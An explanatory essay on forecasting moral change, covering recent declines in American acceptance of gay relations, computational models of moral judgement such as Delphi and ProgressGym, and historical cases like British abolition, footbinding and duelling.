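Changes in the General Social Survey's methods make its recent results harder to use as a test. The survey switched to a web questionnaire in 2021, then combined online questionnaires with in-person and telephone interviews in 2022 and 2024. The survey's *What's New in 2024* warns that apparent changes in opinion in all three surveys may come from the new methods. For example, some people may admit to an unpopular view more readily on a web form than to an interviewer. In 2022 and 2024, the survey's staff randomly chose which people to offer the web form first, so researchers can estimate part of this effect.

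New wording is a separate problem. In 2024 the General Social Survey asked some people whether same-sex couples "have the right to marry one another" (*marsamey*), while the older question asks whether homosexual couples "should have the right" (*marsame*). An opponent of same-sex marriage could agree with the newer statement simply because such marriages are legal. Anyone scoring a forecast of support for same-sex marriage against the 2024 survey should use the older wording or treat the result as a new series.

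Polls by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) provide a check on Gallup's results, which come from small samples. *Survey Shows Support for Same-Sex Marriage Declining* (McCarthy, 2024) reports that support for same-sex marriage in PRRI's polls fell from 69% in 2022 to 67% in 2023. Among Republicans, it fell only from 49% to 47%. PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* found that support for protecting LGBTQ people from discrimination fell from 80% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. These results suggest that the national decline is real, though Gallup's 15-point drop among Republicans in one year may overstate how quickly their views changed.

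Opinion on abortion barely moved over the same period. PRRI's *2024 American Values Atlas Abortion Module Wave 1-4* (2025), based on 22,260 people, found that 63% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, compared with 64% in each of the previous two years. But the share who wanted it legal in all cases fell from 30% in 2022 to 26% in 2024, so some supporters seem to have become less absolute.

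### Possible causes

Generational replacement cannot explain the fall in acceptance of gay relations, so many people must have changed their answers. Adults under 35 were 15 points more accepting than those aged 55 and over in Gallup's 2024 poll and 33 points more accepting in 2026. If young people replaced about 6% of the adult population in four years, gaps of that size would have raised national acceptance by one or two points.

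Republicans may have followed their leaders, which would help explain why the fall was concentrated among them. Gallup notes that the fall coincided with conservative leaders' opposition to diversity programmes, but it does not test whether one caused the other. Most of the fall had happened by May 2023, well before Donald Trump returned to office and signed executive orders on transgender policy, so neither event can explain most of it. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage. Those lawmakers may have been responding to a change in their voters' opinions rather than causing it.

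People can also choose a party that suits their moral views. *Moral Power*, by Goren and Chapp, discusses theories in which opinions about abortion and gay rights change people's party loyalties. If supporters of gay rights left the Republican Party after 2022, acceptance among the remaining Republicans would fall even if nobody changed their mind about gay relations. Such switching could explain part of the widening gap between the parties, but none of the national fall, because it only moves people between groups.

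Voters sometimes react against the party in power, but that could explain only part of the pattern. Acceptance fell while Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, but it rose from 49% to 60% between 2009 and 2016 under Barack Obama, also a Democrat. It also had not recovered from the recent fall by May 2026, more than a year into Trump's second term.

Disputes about gender identity may also have affected views of gay people. The share of Americans who accept changing one's gender fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, and among Republicans it fell from 22% to 5%. The two declines overlap in time and are both steepest among Republicans, but this would also be true if the same leaders had influenced both opinions. Neither these disputes nor leaders' opposition to gay rights readily explains why fewer people accept gambling or animal cloning.

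Gallup's questionnaire allows a partial test of spillover. Interviewers read the list in random order, so some people are asked about changing gender before they are asked about gay relations. If spillover happens within an interview, these people should be less accepting of gay relations than people asked in the opposite order. This effect could have contributed to the drop between 2022 and 2023, because Gallup did not ask about changing gender in 2022. It probably wasn't large, since Gallup did ask about changing gender in 2021 and still found 69% acceptance of gay relations.

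Axios links the wider declines to a Republican resurgence, a conservative backlash and growing religiosity among young men. Gallup's figures on gay relations give little support to an explanation based on young people, since acceptance among adults under 35 rose from 72% in 2024 to 76% in 2025 and 81% in 2026. But Gallup found that young adults had recently become less accepting of pornography and sex between teenagers, so the causes may differ by issue.

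Re-interviewing the same people could distinguish between several of these explanations. If leaders caused the fall, Republicans who followed politics closely should have changed their views first. If spillover caused it, people should have turned against gender change before they turned against gay relations. Polls that interview different people each time cannot show either sequence.

### A pause or a turning point

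Defenders of long-run trends can point out that acceptance of gay relations is still 22 points higher than in 2001, and Gallup reports that most behaviours on its list remain more accepted than they were 25 years ago. Opinion has also recovered from earlier declines. Support for same-sex marriage fell from 46% in 2007 to 40% in 2008 and 2009, then reached 53% in 2011.

An earlier setback lasted much longer. In the General Social Survey, the share who saw nothing wrong with gay relations fell from 16% in 1976 to 12% in 1987, before rising to 61% in 2022. A forecaster in 1987 who saw the fall as temporary would have been right, but one who projected the previous eleven years in log-odds would have predicted about 4% for 2022. The episode therefore supports relying on a long trend through a setback only if the forecaster could tell which trend would last.

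Mälardalen University's *Mathematical models show that we are moving towards a more liberal world* quotes Kimmo Eriksson as saying that even groups with more conservative opinions were gradually becoming more liberal. Republicans' views of gay relations have become less liberal since 2022. Moral argument theory could still be right in the long run, since it allows events to interrupt a trend, but its defenders would need to say how long an interruption can last before it counts as evidence against the theory.

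The next few polls can help settle this. If acceptance of gay relations rises from 62% at its 2001–2022 pace, it will reach about 68% in 2030 and return to its 2022 peak in late 2032. If it stays level, it will still be 62% in 2030, and if it keeps falling at the pace of the past four years, it will be about 52%.

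## Computer models built from recorded judgements and historical texts

Polls track a few dozen moral questions over a few decades, but computer models can learn from much larger records. Some use millions of recorded moral judgements to predict how people will judge new cases, and others use old books to trace how moral views have changed over centuries.

### Delphi

Delphi is a program that takes a short description of a situation and produces a moral verdict. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.7 million judgements, made mostly by educated white Americans whom researchers had paid to do small tasks online. Nearly 90% of the judgements came from a collection about everyday situations.

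Delphi's developers started with a language model already trained on common-sense questions, because judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. They then trained it on situations paired with people's verdicts, without giving it any moral rules. They trace this approach to John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's verdicts on many cases.

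Delphi can respond to context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Someone using the reason model of precedent would first have to list the child's safety and the child's pleasure as factors. Delphi works without such a list, but it doesn't produce a ranking of reasons that a forecaster could inspect.

Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time on cases kept out of its training. The figure for GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023, was 79.5%, but it was given no examples of the crowdworkers' verdicts. Adding examples raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3, from 60.2% to 82.8%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on about 1,700 verdicts, a thousandth of the data, which suggests that most of the verdicts were easy to predict.

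Delphi did worse when the public chose the questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to its website got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site added a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's developers found it struggled with acts that might be illegal, such as running a red light. These examples show that an accuracy of 92.8% on one collection of questions may not carry over to another. Many visitors were trying to make Delphi fail, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

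That figure also measures only how well Delphi predicts verdicts on new cases from the same period, not later verdicts, because researchers released the collections it was built from at around the same time, in about 2020. A similar program built in 2001, before most Americans accepted gay relations, might have predicted that year's majority verdicts almost perfectly, even on situations it had never seen. By 2022, many of its verdicts about gay couples would no longer have matched the majority's.

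If nobody retrains Delphi, its verdicts are in effect a forecast that moral judgements on a huge number of questions will stay the same. Researchers could test this forecast by putting the same situations to new crowdworkers in 2030 and seeing which verdicts had changed.

### Principles, cases and novel situations

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, by Caputo, argues that AI developers and judges must both apply past guidance to situations that nobody foresaw. It compares two ways of training AI systems to follow human values with two theories of how judges should decide cases.

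In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, and a model learns to prefer answers that fit them. Caputo likens this to Ronald Dworkin's theory of judging by principle. But a principle can be too vague to settle a new case. Anthropic's researchers tried training a model to do what is "good for humanity", and acknowledged that the model's interpretation of this phrase would depend on culture and probably vary by language and era. Someone who knew only the principle could not predict the model's verdict on an unfamiliar question.

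A team at the University of Washington proposed using cases instead. It collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which features affected how an AI should respond, such as the user's location or whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then produced variations on each case, for example by changing someone's age, and members of the public judged possible responses. The team wants AI systems to learn from these judgements how to treat new cases. When Caputo described the method, nobody had used it to train a language model. He has since begun working with the team.

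Caputo compares this method with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. If people's verdicts about an online service change when the user is a child, a model can learn that age matters. But any two cases have countless similarities and differences, and Sunstein concedes that analogy alone cannot determine which similarities are relevant. The Washington team leaves that choice to experts. If the experts had considered only age and location, the collection would not show how much it matters in a new case whether the user is a person or another AI system.

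Sunstein thinks analogy is useful partly because it lets people agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it, which he calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. This is a weakness for forecasting, because a shared verdict can hide different reasons that will later lead people to disagree, as with the two opponents of the death penalty.

Caputo suggests combining the two methods. People would choose principles, a language model would generate difficult cases for each one, and the public would decide them. If people who favoured different principles reached the same verdict, that verdict would become a fixed point for judging later cases. He also recommends using examples from different cultures and periods, because practices can change while the value behind them stays the same. For instance, piety leads some people to cover their heads to pray and others to uncover them. Caputo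 says researchers need to test these proposals.

He also suggests training a program on past rulings to check whether a judge's decision fits them, but notes that it would have to allow for changes in the law. In 1919 the US Supreme Court let the government punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". Fifty years later it replaced this test with a stricter one, which required that the speech be likely to cause imminent lawless action. A program trained on the earlier cases could have flagged the later decision as a departure from them, but that would not have helped anyone predict it.

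### Whether encoding a consensus slows moral change

A widely used model could also influence the judgements it predicts. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (2021), Ben Kenward and Thomas Sinclair argue that machines designed to express the current moral consensus may reinforce it and so hold back moral progress. They think this is especially dangerous for the environment, where they consider prevailing norms inadequate. For example, if an assistant with millions of users always treated frequent flying as acceptable because most people in its data did, some users who had begun to have doubts might drop them.

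Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, share this concern, and cite an experiment in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model changed people's views. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and other researchers reported that the diversity of users' conversations with GPT models fell suddenly after new versions came out. This is consistent with models narrowing people's opinions, but it could have other explanations, such as changes in who used the models or what they used them for.

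Defenders of such models can reply that a description of people's judgements need not be used as advice. Jiang and colleagues, for example, released their collection without endorsing the judgements in it. Developers can also retrain a model as opinion changes. But users may treat the model's verdicts as advice anyway, and retraining does not help much if the old model has influenced the people who supply the new judgements. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that building in more progressive norms could also hold back progress, so their objection does not show that developers should instead use their own guesses about the future.

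If people defer to a model that repeats today's consensus, opinion will change less and the model's predictions will look more accurate. The predictions would then have influenced the opinions they were meant to predict, much as a Supreme Court ruling can shift public opinion. The best test of a model's predictions would therefore use people who had not seen them.

### Moral sentiment in two centuries of books

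To study change over longer periods, researchers need evidence from before opinion polls existed. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) looked for it in books published between 1800 and 2000. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that place two words close together if they appear in similar contexts. They used a separate set of vectors for each decade to track how close a word such as "slavery" was to words for virtue and vice.

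The words for virtue and vice came from a dictionary that psychologists published in 2009. The simplest of the four models averages the vectors of the virtue words, does the same for the vice words, and measures how far the word being studied is from each average. It then converts the distances into probabilities:

probability of a class ∝ exp(−distance from that class's average)

If "slavery" were at a distance of 1.5 from virtue and 1.0 from vice, the two values would be 0.22 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives a 38% probability of virtue and a 62% probability of vice. The same method estimates whether a word is morally relevant and which of ten categories, such as fairness or betrayal, it belongs to.

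The results match some well-known history. At the start of the nineteenth century, "slavery" was on the border between virtue and vice. It then moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the time of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved from vice to virtue.

To test the method, the researchers removed one dictionary word at a time and had the model classify it from the rest. Using vectors from the 1990s, the model correctly separated virtue words from vice words 90% of the time and chose the right category out of ten 59% of the time. On a much smaller collection of American texts, those figures fell to 80% and 40%. The model's estimates of virtue also correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant thousands of words were. This is a loose check because, as the researchers note, a word like "dessert" is pleasant without being moral.

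A closer comparison used a 2013 survey that asked people in 40 countries whether they considered eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality, morally acceptable. The model's estimates visibly corresponded to the answers, but eight topics are too few to show how accurate it is. The books were also in English, but most of the countries were not English-speaking.

A word's context is an imperfect measure of moral judgement. An abolitionist and a slaveholder might both have used "slavery" near words for cruelty, the abolitionist to allege it and the slaveholder to deny it. Words also change meaning. "Gay" came to mean homosexual only in the 1930s, so its earlier uses are not evidence of how people judged homosexuality. Some of the other results are hard to interpret. For example, "cheerfulness" is among the ten words that moved most strongly towards vice.

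Xie and colleagues describe past change and do not forecast later decades. Someone could test whether their method helps with forecasting by fitting trends to the word vectors up to 1950 and using them to predict the vectors for the 1990s. They would need to choose the words carefully, because anyone who picks "slavery" already knows how moral views of it changed.

The books also represent authors better than they represent the public. Google's collection, which supplied the main data, counts each book once, however many people read it. Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds showed in 2015 that scientific writing made up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century. A word could therefore appear to lose moral meaning only because more of the books were technical.

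### One language model per century

ProgressGym goes back further and does attempt prediction. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3, a modern language model, on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st. Each copy stands in for the people of its century.

The researchers asked each of these models thousands of moral questions, including choices between moral rules and questions about loyalty or the model's worldview. They summarized each model's answers as 19 numbers, one for each dimension of value, and compared models by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions.

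One of the tasks, PG-Predict, tests whether a method can predict later values. At each step, the method receives one more century's preferences between pairs of answers and uses them to train another model. The test compares that model's values with those of the century models. Similarity to the models of later centuries counts for more, and a perfect score is 45.

The simplest method trains the model on the latest century's preferences and predicts no further change. It is the equivalent of a no-change forecast. The other methods extend the past pattern for each question. If a century's preference for one answer over another is coded as +1 or −1, the formulas in the researchers' proof give these forecasts:

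- Straight line, one century ahead: 2 × latest − previous
- Curve, two centuries ahead: 6 × latest − 8 × previous + 3 × the one before

If the preference changed from −1 to +1 in the latest century, the straight line gives +3, a stronger preference for the new answer. The curve can give strange results. For a preference that was −1 and then +1 for two centuries, it gives −5, a strong return to the old answer. Elsewhere the paper states the rule differently, so that the first method would repeat the latest preference and the second would follow a straight line.

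Coding each preference as +1 or −1 also loses information. A rise in support from 55% to 95% would look like no change, while a rise from 49% to 51% would look like a complete reversal.

The table shows the PG-Predict scores. RLHF and DPO both train a model on preferences, but RLHF first builds a separate model to score answers, which DPO doesn't use. "Continued" means that each century's training started from the model trained on the previous century, and "fresh" means that it started from the original model.

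| Method | RLHF, continued | RLHF, fresh | DPO, continued | DPO, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| First-order, one century ahead | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Second-order, two centuries ahead | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

The best score, 31.7, came from a method that did not extrapolate. Extrapolation slightly lowered the scores with DPO. It raised them considerably with RLHF when training started afresh, but even the best of those scores was below every DPO score. The training method therefore affected the scores more than extrapolation did.

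The very low scores may be due to damaged models rather than bad forecasts. Repeated training sometimes left a model unable to answer the questions, and the test counted those rounds as zero. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

ProgressGym also has a task based on the worry about consensus, in which the AI model influences the model that represents people. The best method with extrapolation scored 39.0 out of 45 on this task and the best without it scored 38.6, so trying to anticipate change made little difference here too.

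### How historical are the historical models?

Llama 3 was trained on modern text about the abolition of slavery and the decline of monarchy before the researchers trained it on any medieval writing. When they prompted the 13th-century model about God and the king, it generated the statement that many monarchies consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia entry than the view of a medieval subject. A model that retains modern knowledge could make earlier values look closer to later ones than they were, and so make future values seem easier to predict.

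The researchers also had another language model, the modern Mistral-7B, correct scanning errors in the texts and translate old or foreign ones into modern English. This may have changed the texts' moral language.

The dates can also be misleading. One sample text, dated 1269, is an English translation of *The Lady Poverty*, a Latin allegory about Saint Francis. Another, dated 1831, is an abridgement of a book by Lord Kames, who died in 1782, and it quotes Shakespeare. Treating its contents as nineteenth-century opinion would make moral change look slower than it was.

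More than 99% of the documents are in English, though much of Europe's medieval writing was in Latin. Few people in the 13th century could write, and many of those who could were clergy or officials. The texts from later centuries include far more kinds of author and document. Some apparent changes in values may therefore come from changes in who was writing, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also used present-day questionnaires and removed questions that depended on knowledge of a particular period. This makes the centuries comparable but leaves out much of what people in earlier centuries disagreed about, such as whether a Christian could charge interest or whether a king could choose his subjects' religion.

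The century models all gave similar answers on basic moral concerns. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these parts of morality have been relatively stable. But the models all began as copies of Llama 3, which would also make their answers similar. The researchers concede that the models seem limited in how well they can reflect historical trends, and they later trained a second set to try to improve this.

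Even perfect models would provide little evidence about forecasting, because they would cover only nine centuries. A forecaster who needs three centuries of data to fit a curve and predicts two centuries ahead can check only five forecasts, for the 17th to the 21st century. These forecasts share much of their data, so they are not independent tests.

### Models trained only on older texts

More recent work suggests that training a modern model further on old texts does not remove the effects of its earlier training. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens tried to make modern language models write like people of the past. Showing a model examples of period prose did not work. Further training on such prose produced text that a computer judge could not distinguish from real period prose, but human readers still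 could. Underwood and his colleagues tentatively concluded that researchers may need to train models on period texts from the start.

Several groups have begun training language models only on texts written before a cutoff date. In 2025, researchers led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on texts up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. Songrun He and colleagues, in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), built models for financial research with cutoffs in successive years from 1999.

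These models make a time-ordered test possible. A researcher could ask the 1913 model about women's suffrage or colonial rule, because its training texts don't include how those disputes ended. But its answers would reflect what people had written by 1913, so on their own they would be another no-change forecast. To predict later views, the researcher would also need a way to project change, such as comparing models from several earlier dates.

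Far less text also survives from before 1913 than exists today, so a model trained on it may answer badly because it is less capable, not because people then thought differently. Researchers could compare the answers of the models for 1999 onwards with opinion polls to see how well they match what people believed.

### Filling in and forecasting survey answers

In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee trained a language model directly on the answers that 68,846 Americans gave to 3,110 opinion questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The model learned from the wording of each question, each person's other answers and the year of the survey.

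When Kim and Lee hid a question's results for some years, the model's estimates of public opinion had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual results. This makes the model useful for filling gaps in old surveys. But it could learn from answers to the same question in other years, including later ones. If 50% of people supported something in 2002 and 63% did in 2018, estimating support in 2010 is much easier than it would have been for someone living in 2010.

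A correlation of 0.98 is also less impressive than it sounds, because support varies much more between questions than from year to year. Suppose support has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the questions, and then rises or falls by about five points on each, regardless of where it started. Using the old figures as predictions would give a correlation of about 0.98 with the new ones, without predicting any of the changes.

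The correlation fell to 0.67 for questions the model had not been trained on in any year. This resembles predicting opinion on a new moral issue, but the model still had the same people's answers to other questions from the same period, which a forecaster would not have.

In 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained models on how different groups of Americans had answered 3,362 survey questions. This reduced the gap between the models' predictions and the actual answers by up to 46%, and predictions also improved on surveys that were not used in training. As with Delphi, though, predicting answers to new questions does not show that a model can predict how answers to the same question will change over time.

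General-purpose chatbots add another difficulty, because companies keep changing them. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as Americans of various backgrounds would. On average, its answers were close to those of real people, but they varied too little, and the same instructions produced different results three months later. Researchers who used such answers to track moral opinion could mistake a software update for a change in public attitudes.

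The fall in American acceptance of gay relations would be a hard test for any of these methods. Researchers could use a model whose training data ended in 2021, before the fall began, to forecast Gallup's results for 2022 to 2026, and compare its errors with those of a no-change forecast. They should include the other behaviours on Gallup's list, since a model that predicted falling acceptance of everything would be right about gay relations for the wrong reason.

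## Historical cases of sharp moral change

In English books, the word "slavery" became gradually more associated with vice throughout the nineteenth century. British law changed much faster. Parliament ended the country's slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, after protecting both for generations. Philosophers call a rapid, deep change in a society's moral judgements or concepts a *moral revolution*. Such changes are a hard test for forecasting, because methods that work when opinion changes gradually may fail when it changes suddenly.

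### What counts as a moral revolution

Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, find that philosophers broadly agree that a moral revolution happens to a group rather than one person, and that it changes what people do as well as what they think. Dan Lowe's definition is the easiest to test. He says a revolution has happened when a substantial majority of a society accepts a general moral belief that a substantial majority used to reject. The change in American opinion on gay relations since the late 1980s arguably qualifies.

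Philosophers disagree about how quickly moral revolutions happen. Kwame Anthony Appiah defines a revolution as a large change in a short time. Robert Baker thinks many generations may pass between someone first having a revolutionary idea and a community acting on it, and Nigel Pleasants agrees that such change is often slow. Klenk and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, because a long period of argument and campaigning can end in a sudden change of behaviour. A forecaster who noticed the campaigning could then predict the direction of change but be wrong about the date by a century.

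### Honour, dissidents and social movements

In *The Honor Code* (2010), Appiah argues that people knew the moral arguments against duelling, footbinding and slavery long before they gave up these practices. He argues that they gave them up when their sense of honour changed, and by honour he means being entitled to respect. In Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?*, he says that reformers can help start such a change by connecting their arguments with dishonour and organising people committed to the new norm. On this account, a forecaster should look for practices that have begun to embarrass the people who follow them.

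Baker compares moral revolutions with scientific ones, drawing on the historian Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a shared framework, or *paradigm*, until results that do not fit it cause a crisis and a rival framework replaces it. For Baker, a moral revolution begins when dissidents encounter a problem that accepted morality handles badly and campaign for a new set of standards. He distinguishes revolution from *reform*, which is deliberate change within the old standards, and from *drift*, which is change that nobody intended.

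The comparison with science has had critics since the 1970s, when Palmer and Schagrin argued that morality has nothing like a scientific anomaly or crisis. Pleasants replies that their idea of normal science was too strict, and that the moral equivalent of a paradigm is the everyday practice that ordinary people share. He adds that a revolution can stall because nobody has described a workable alternative.

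Elizabeth Anderson, who has written about the end of slavery, puts more weight on the people who suffer under a practice. She argues that powerful people's moral reasoning tends to favour their own interests, and that protest and resistance correct this bias better than argument alone. Working examples of another way of life also help to correct it. Someone using her account would ask whether the victims of a practice can make others listen.

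Cecilie Eriksen doubts that any short list of causes explains moral revolutions in general, although research might find the most likely causes within one area, such as law or schooling. If she is right, a forecaster cannot assume that what ended duelling will also end another practice.

The philosophers in the review agree that rational argument never produces a moral revolution by itself. This need not conflict with moral argument theory, which Strimling and colleagues used to forecast American opinion. The theory concerns people answering survey questions, who lose nothing by changing their minds, whereas a planter who came to think slavery wrong stood to lose his fortune.

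### British abolition

In the 1760s Adam Smith told his students in Glasgow that slavery would almost certainly never disappear everywhere. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* reports that he traced slavery to a tyrannical disposition he thought nearly natural to mankind. He did not expect republics to abolish it, and he thought nobles in a monarchy would rebel rather than give up such valuable property. He even doubted that Scotland's coal miners, who were then legally bound to their mines, would ever go free. Parliament began freeing them in 1775 and finished in 1799.

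Smith's forecast that slavery would continue fitted the historical record he had, and anyone who simply assumed no change would have predicted the same. Nearly every society he knew of had practised slavery, and philosophers from Aristotle to Locke had defended some form of it. Britain had become the largest buyer of slaves in the Atlantic trade.

A small group of activists began campaigning against the slave trade in London in the late 1780s. Within a few years, people all over the country were petitioning Parliament, and many were boycotting sugar grown by slaves. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that "no one could have predicted" at the time how rapidly the movement would spread. The House of Commons passed a measure against the trade in 1792, but the Lords blocked it, and a backlash against the French Revolution then halted the campaign. A forecaster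 who extrapolated from the campaign's growth in 1792 would have been right that Parliament would abolish the trade, but would have expected it about fifteen years too soon. About 1.5 million people signed petitions against slavery in the months before Parliament voted in 1833 to free some 800,000 slaves.

Economic trends would have been no better guide, since an observer in 1800 who knew how profitable slavery was would have had good reason to expect more of it. Research by Seymour Drescher and others found that the British slave system was expanding at the start of the nineteenth century. Drescher concluded, according to the New York Review of Books, that ending the slave trade was like economic suicide for an important part of the economy. These findings challenged the historian Eric Williams's earlier argument, made in 1944, that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies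 were in decline and free trade was replacing the system that had protected them.

Historians still disagree about how easily abolition might never have happened. Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was very unlikely, given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that the American Revolution created unusual conditions for it. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, and after Britain lost the war, many Britons wanted to reform their empire. The philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the unusual conditions, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made under them.

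Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion for abolition and leaves out revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. Smith also overlooked the possibility of such payments. He assumed that owners would never accept losing their property, but Parliament bought them out for £20 million.

Brown concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened without the abolitionist movement. If he is right that abolition was unlikely, a forecaster in 1760 who gave it a 5% chance of happening by 1833 may have judged well, even though it happened. We cannot tell from a single case whether such a forecast was bad or the event really was improbable.

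A very attentive observer could perhaps have seen an early sign of changing attitudes to slavery among the Quakers. A few had questioned slavery since the 1680s, and between 1758 and 1761 the Society of Friends resolved to end slaveholding among its members. Brown notes that this opposition grew in places such as Pennsylvania, where slavery existed but the economy did not depend on it. It never took hold among the Quakers of Barbados, where the economy depended on sugar. But the Quakers were few, and at first they were mainly setting rules for their own members. Their views were also an unreliable guide to later British opinion, since they refused to fight in wars and the rest of Britain did not adopt their pacifism.

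Another complication is that many Britons already sensed that slavery was wrong but regarded it as a distant fact of life. A pollster in 1760 might therefore have found many people who condemned slavery and hardly any who thought Parliament should end it. To forecast abolition, she would have needed to ask about both judgements.

### Footbinding and duelling

For centuries, Chinese mothers bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the feet stayed a few inches long. The practice was excruciating, and educated critics condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and again in 1847, according to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996). A book published in 1899 reported that reform-minded Chinese women thought footbinding useless but believed that people could give it up only "by degrees".

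In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of foot-binding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. The zero must refer to girls rather than all women, because many women who had bound feet in 1899 were still alive in 1919.

A forecaster in 1899 who had the first two figures could have made any of these predictions for 1919:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No change | 94% |
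| Straight line in percentage points | 84% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 28% |

The log-odds forecast is by far the closest, because a fall from 99% to 94% is a large change in the odds of having bound feet, from 99:1 to about 16:1. But the forecast depends heavily on the 1889 figure. If that had been 98% instead of 99%, the forecast would have been 62%, more than 30 percentage points higher.

Mackie attributes the speed of the change to how families arranged marriages. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they feared that nobody would marry them otherwise, so even parents who disliked the custom could not safely stop alone. From 1874, reform societies asked parents to promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The largest Chinese society eventually had 300,000 members. On this account, disapproval could build for decades with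 little effect on behaviour, and a forecaster who looked only at behaviour would have missed it.

Later researchers put more weight on girls' work in explaining footbinding. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from inland China. Girls who made thread, cloth or other handicrafts for sale were more likely to have had bound feet, whereas knowing as a girl that the government had banned footbinding made no detectable difference. The second finding is only indirect evidence about the bans, since parents made the decision and may have known things their daughters did not. The custom also lasted longer in these areas than in the cities, and 57% of the women born before 1943 had had bound feet at some time.

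In Taiwan, the share of women with bound feet fell from about 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, link much of this decline to sugarcane, which needed more female field workers than rice did. They used the locations of railways built only for cane to separate the crop's effect from other differences between townships, and found that more women unbound their feet where more land was converted to cane. The Japanese colonial government had also campaigned against footbinding since 1895, but this had mostly discouraged parents from binding young girls' feet.

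If changes in work ended footbinding, a forecaster would have needed to predict the demand for cane and homemade thread, and records of moral opinion would have been little help. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips report that footbinding disappeared even though women still believed, mostly wrongly, that it led to a better marriage, so the practice could end before people changed their minds about it.

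Duelling in Britain would have misled anyone forecasting from trends. The Independent's *The Honour Code* notes that duelling was illegal, that the church had long called it immoral and that Enlightenment philosophers had called it irrational. Yet duels became more common during the Napoleonic Wars, and in 1829 the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought one with an earl who had insulted him. One of the last fatal duels in England took place in 1852. Appiah thinks duelling lost its prestige as merchants and lawyers took it up and newspapers mocked it. So its spread among the middle classes may have helped to end it, though a forecaster could have taken that spread as a sign that duelling would last.

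A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepts much of Appiah's history but doubts that honour alone explains the changes he describes, and thinks the old moral arguments gained force as British society changed. On either account, someone counting the arguments against duelling in 1800 would have found the same ones that had failed for centuries, with nothing to indicate that they were about to succeed.

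### Naming sexual harassment

Records of past judgements are even less useful when people later judge by a concept that did not exist when the records were made. In 1974 Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a senior scientist repeatedly groped her. She applied for unemployment benefit, but officials refused it because they classed her reasons for leaving as personal. The following spring, women in Ithaca who were helping her planned a public meeting and needed a name for what had happened to so many of them. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before settling on "sexual harassment".

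The term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, so a pollster in 1950 could not have asked Americans about it by name. If she had described a manager who tells his secretary to sleep with him or lose her job, many people would probably have condemned him. But they might have called him a cad, or blamed the secretary for encouraging him. Few would have said that her employer had discriminated against her, as American law later held. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor harassed her, and she struggled to explain why when she applied for unemployment benefits. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses her story to show that people without a shared concept can struggle to explain a wrong even to themselves.

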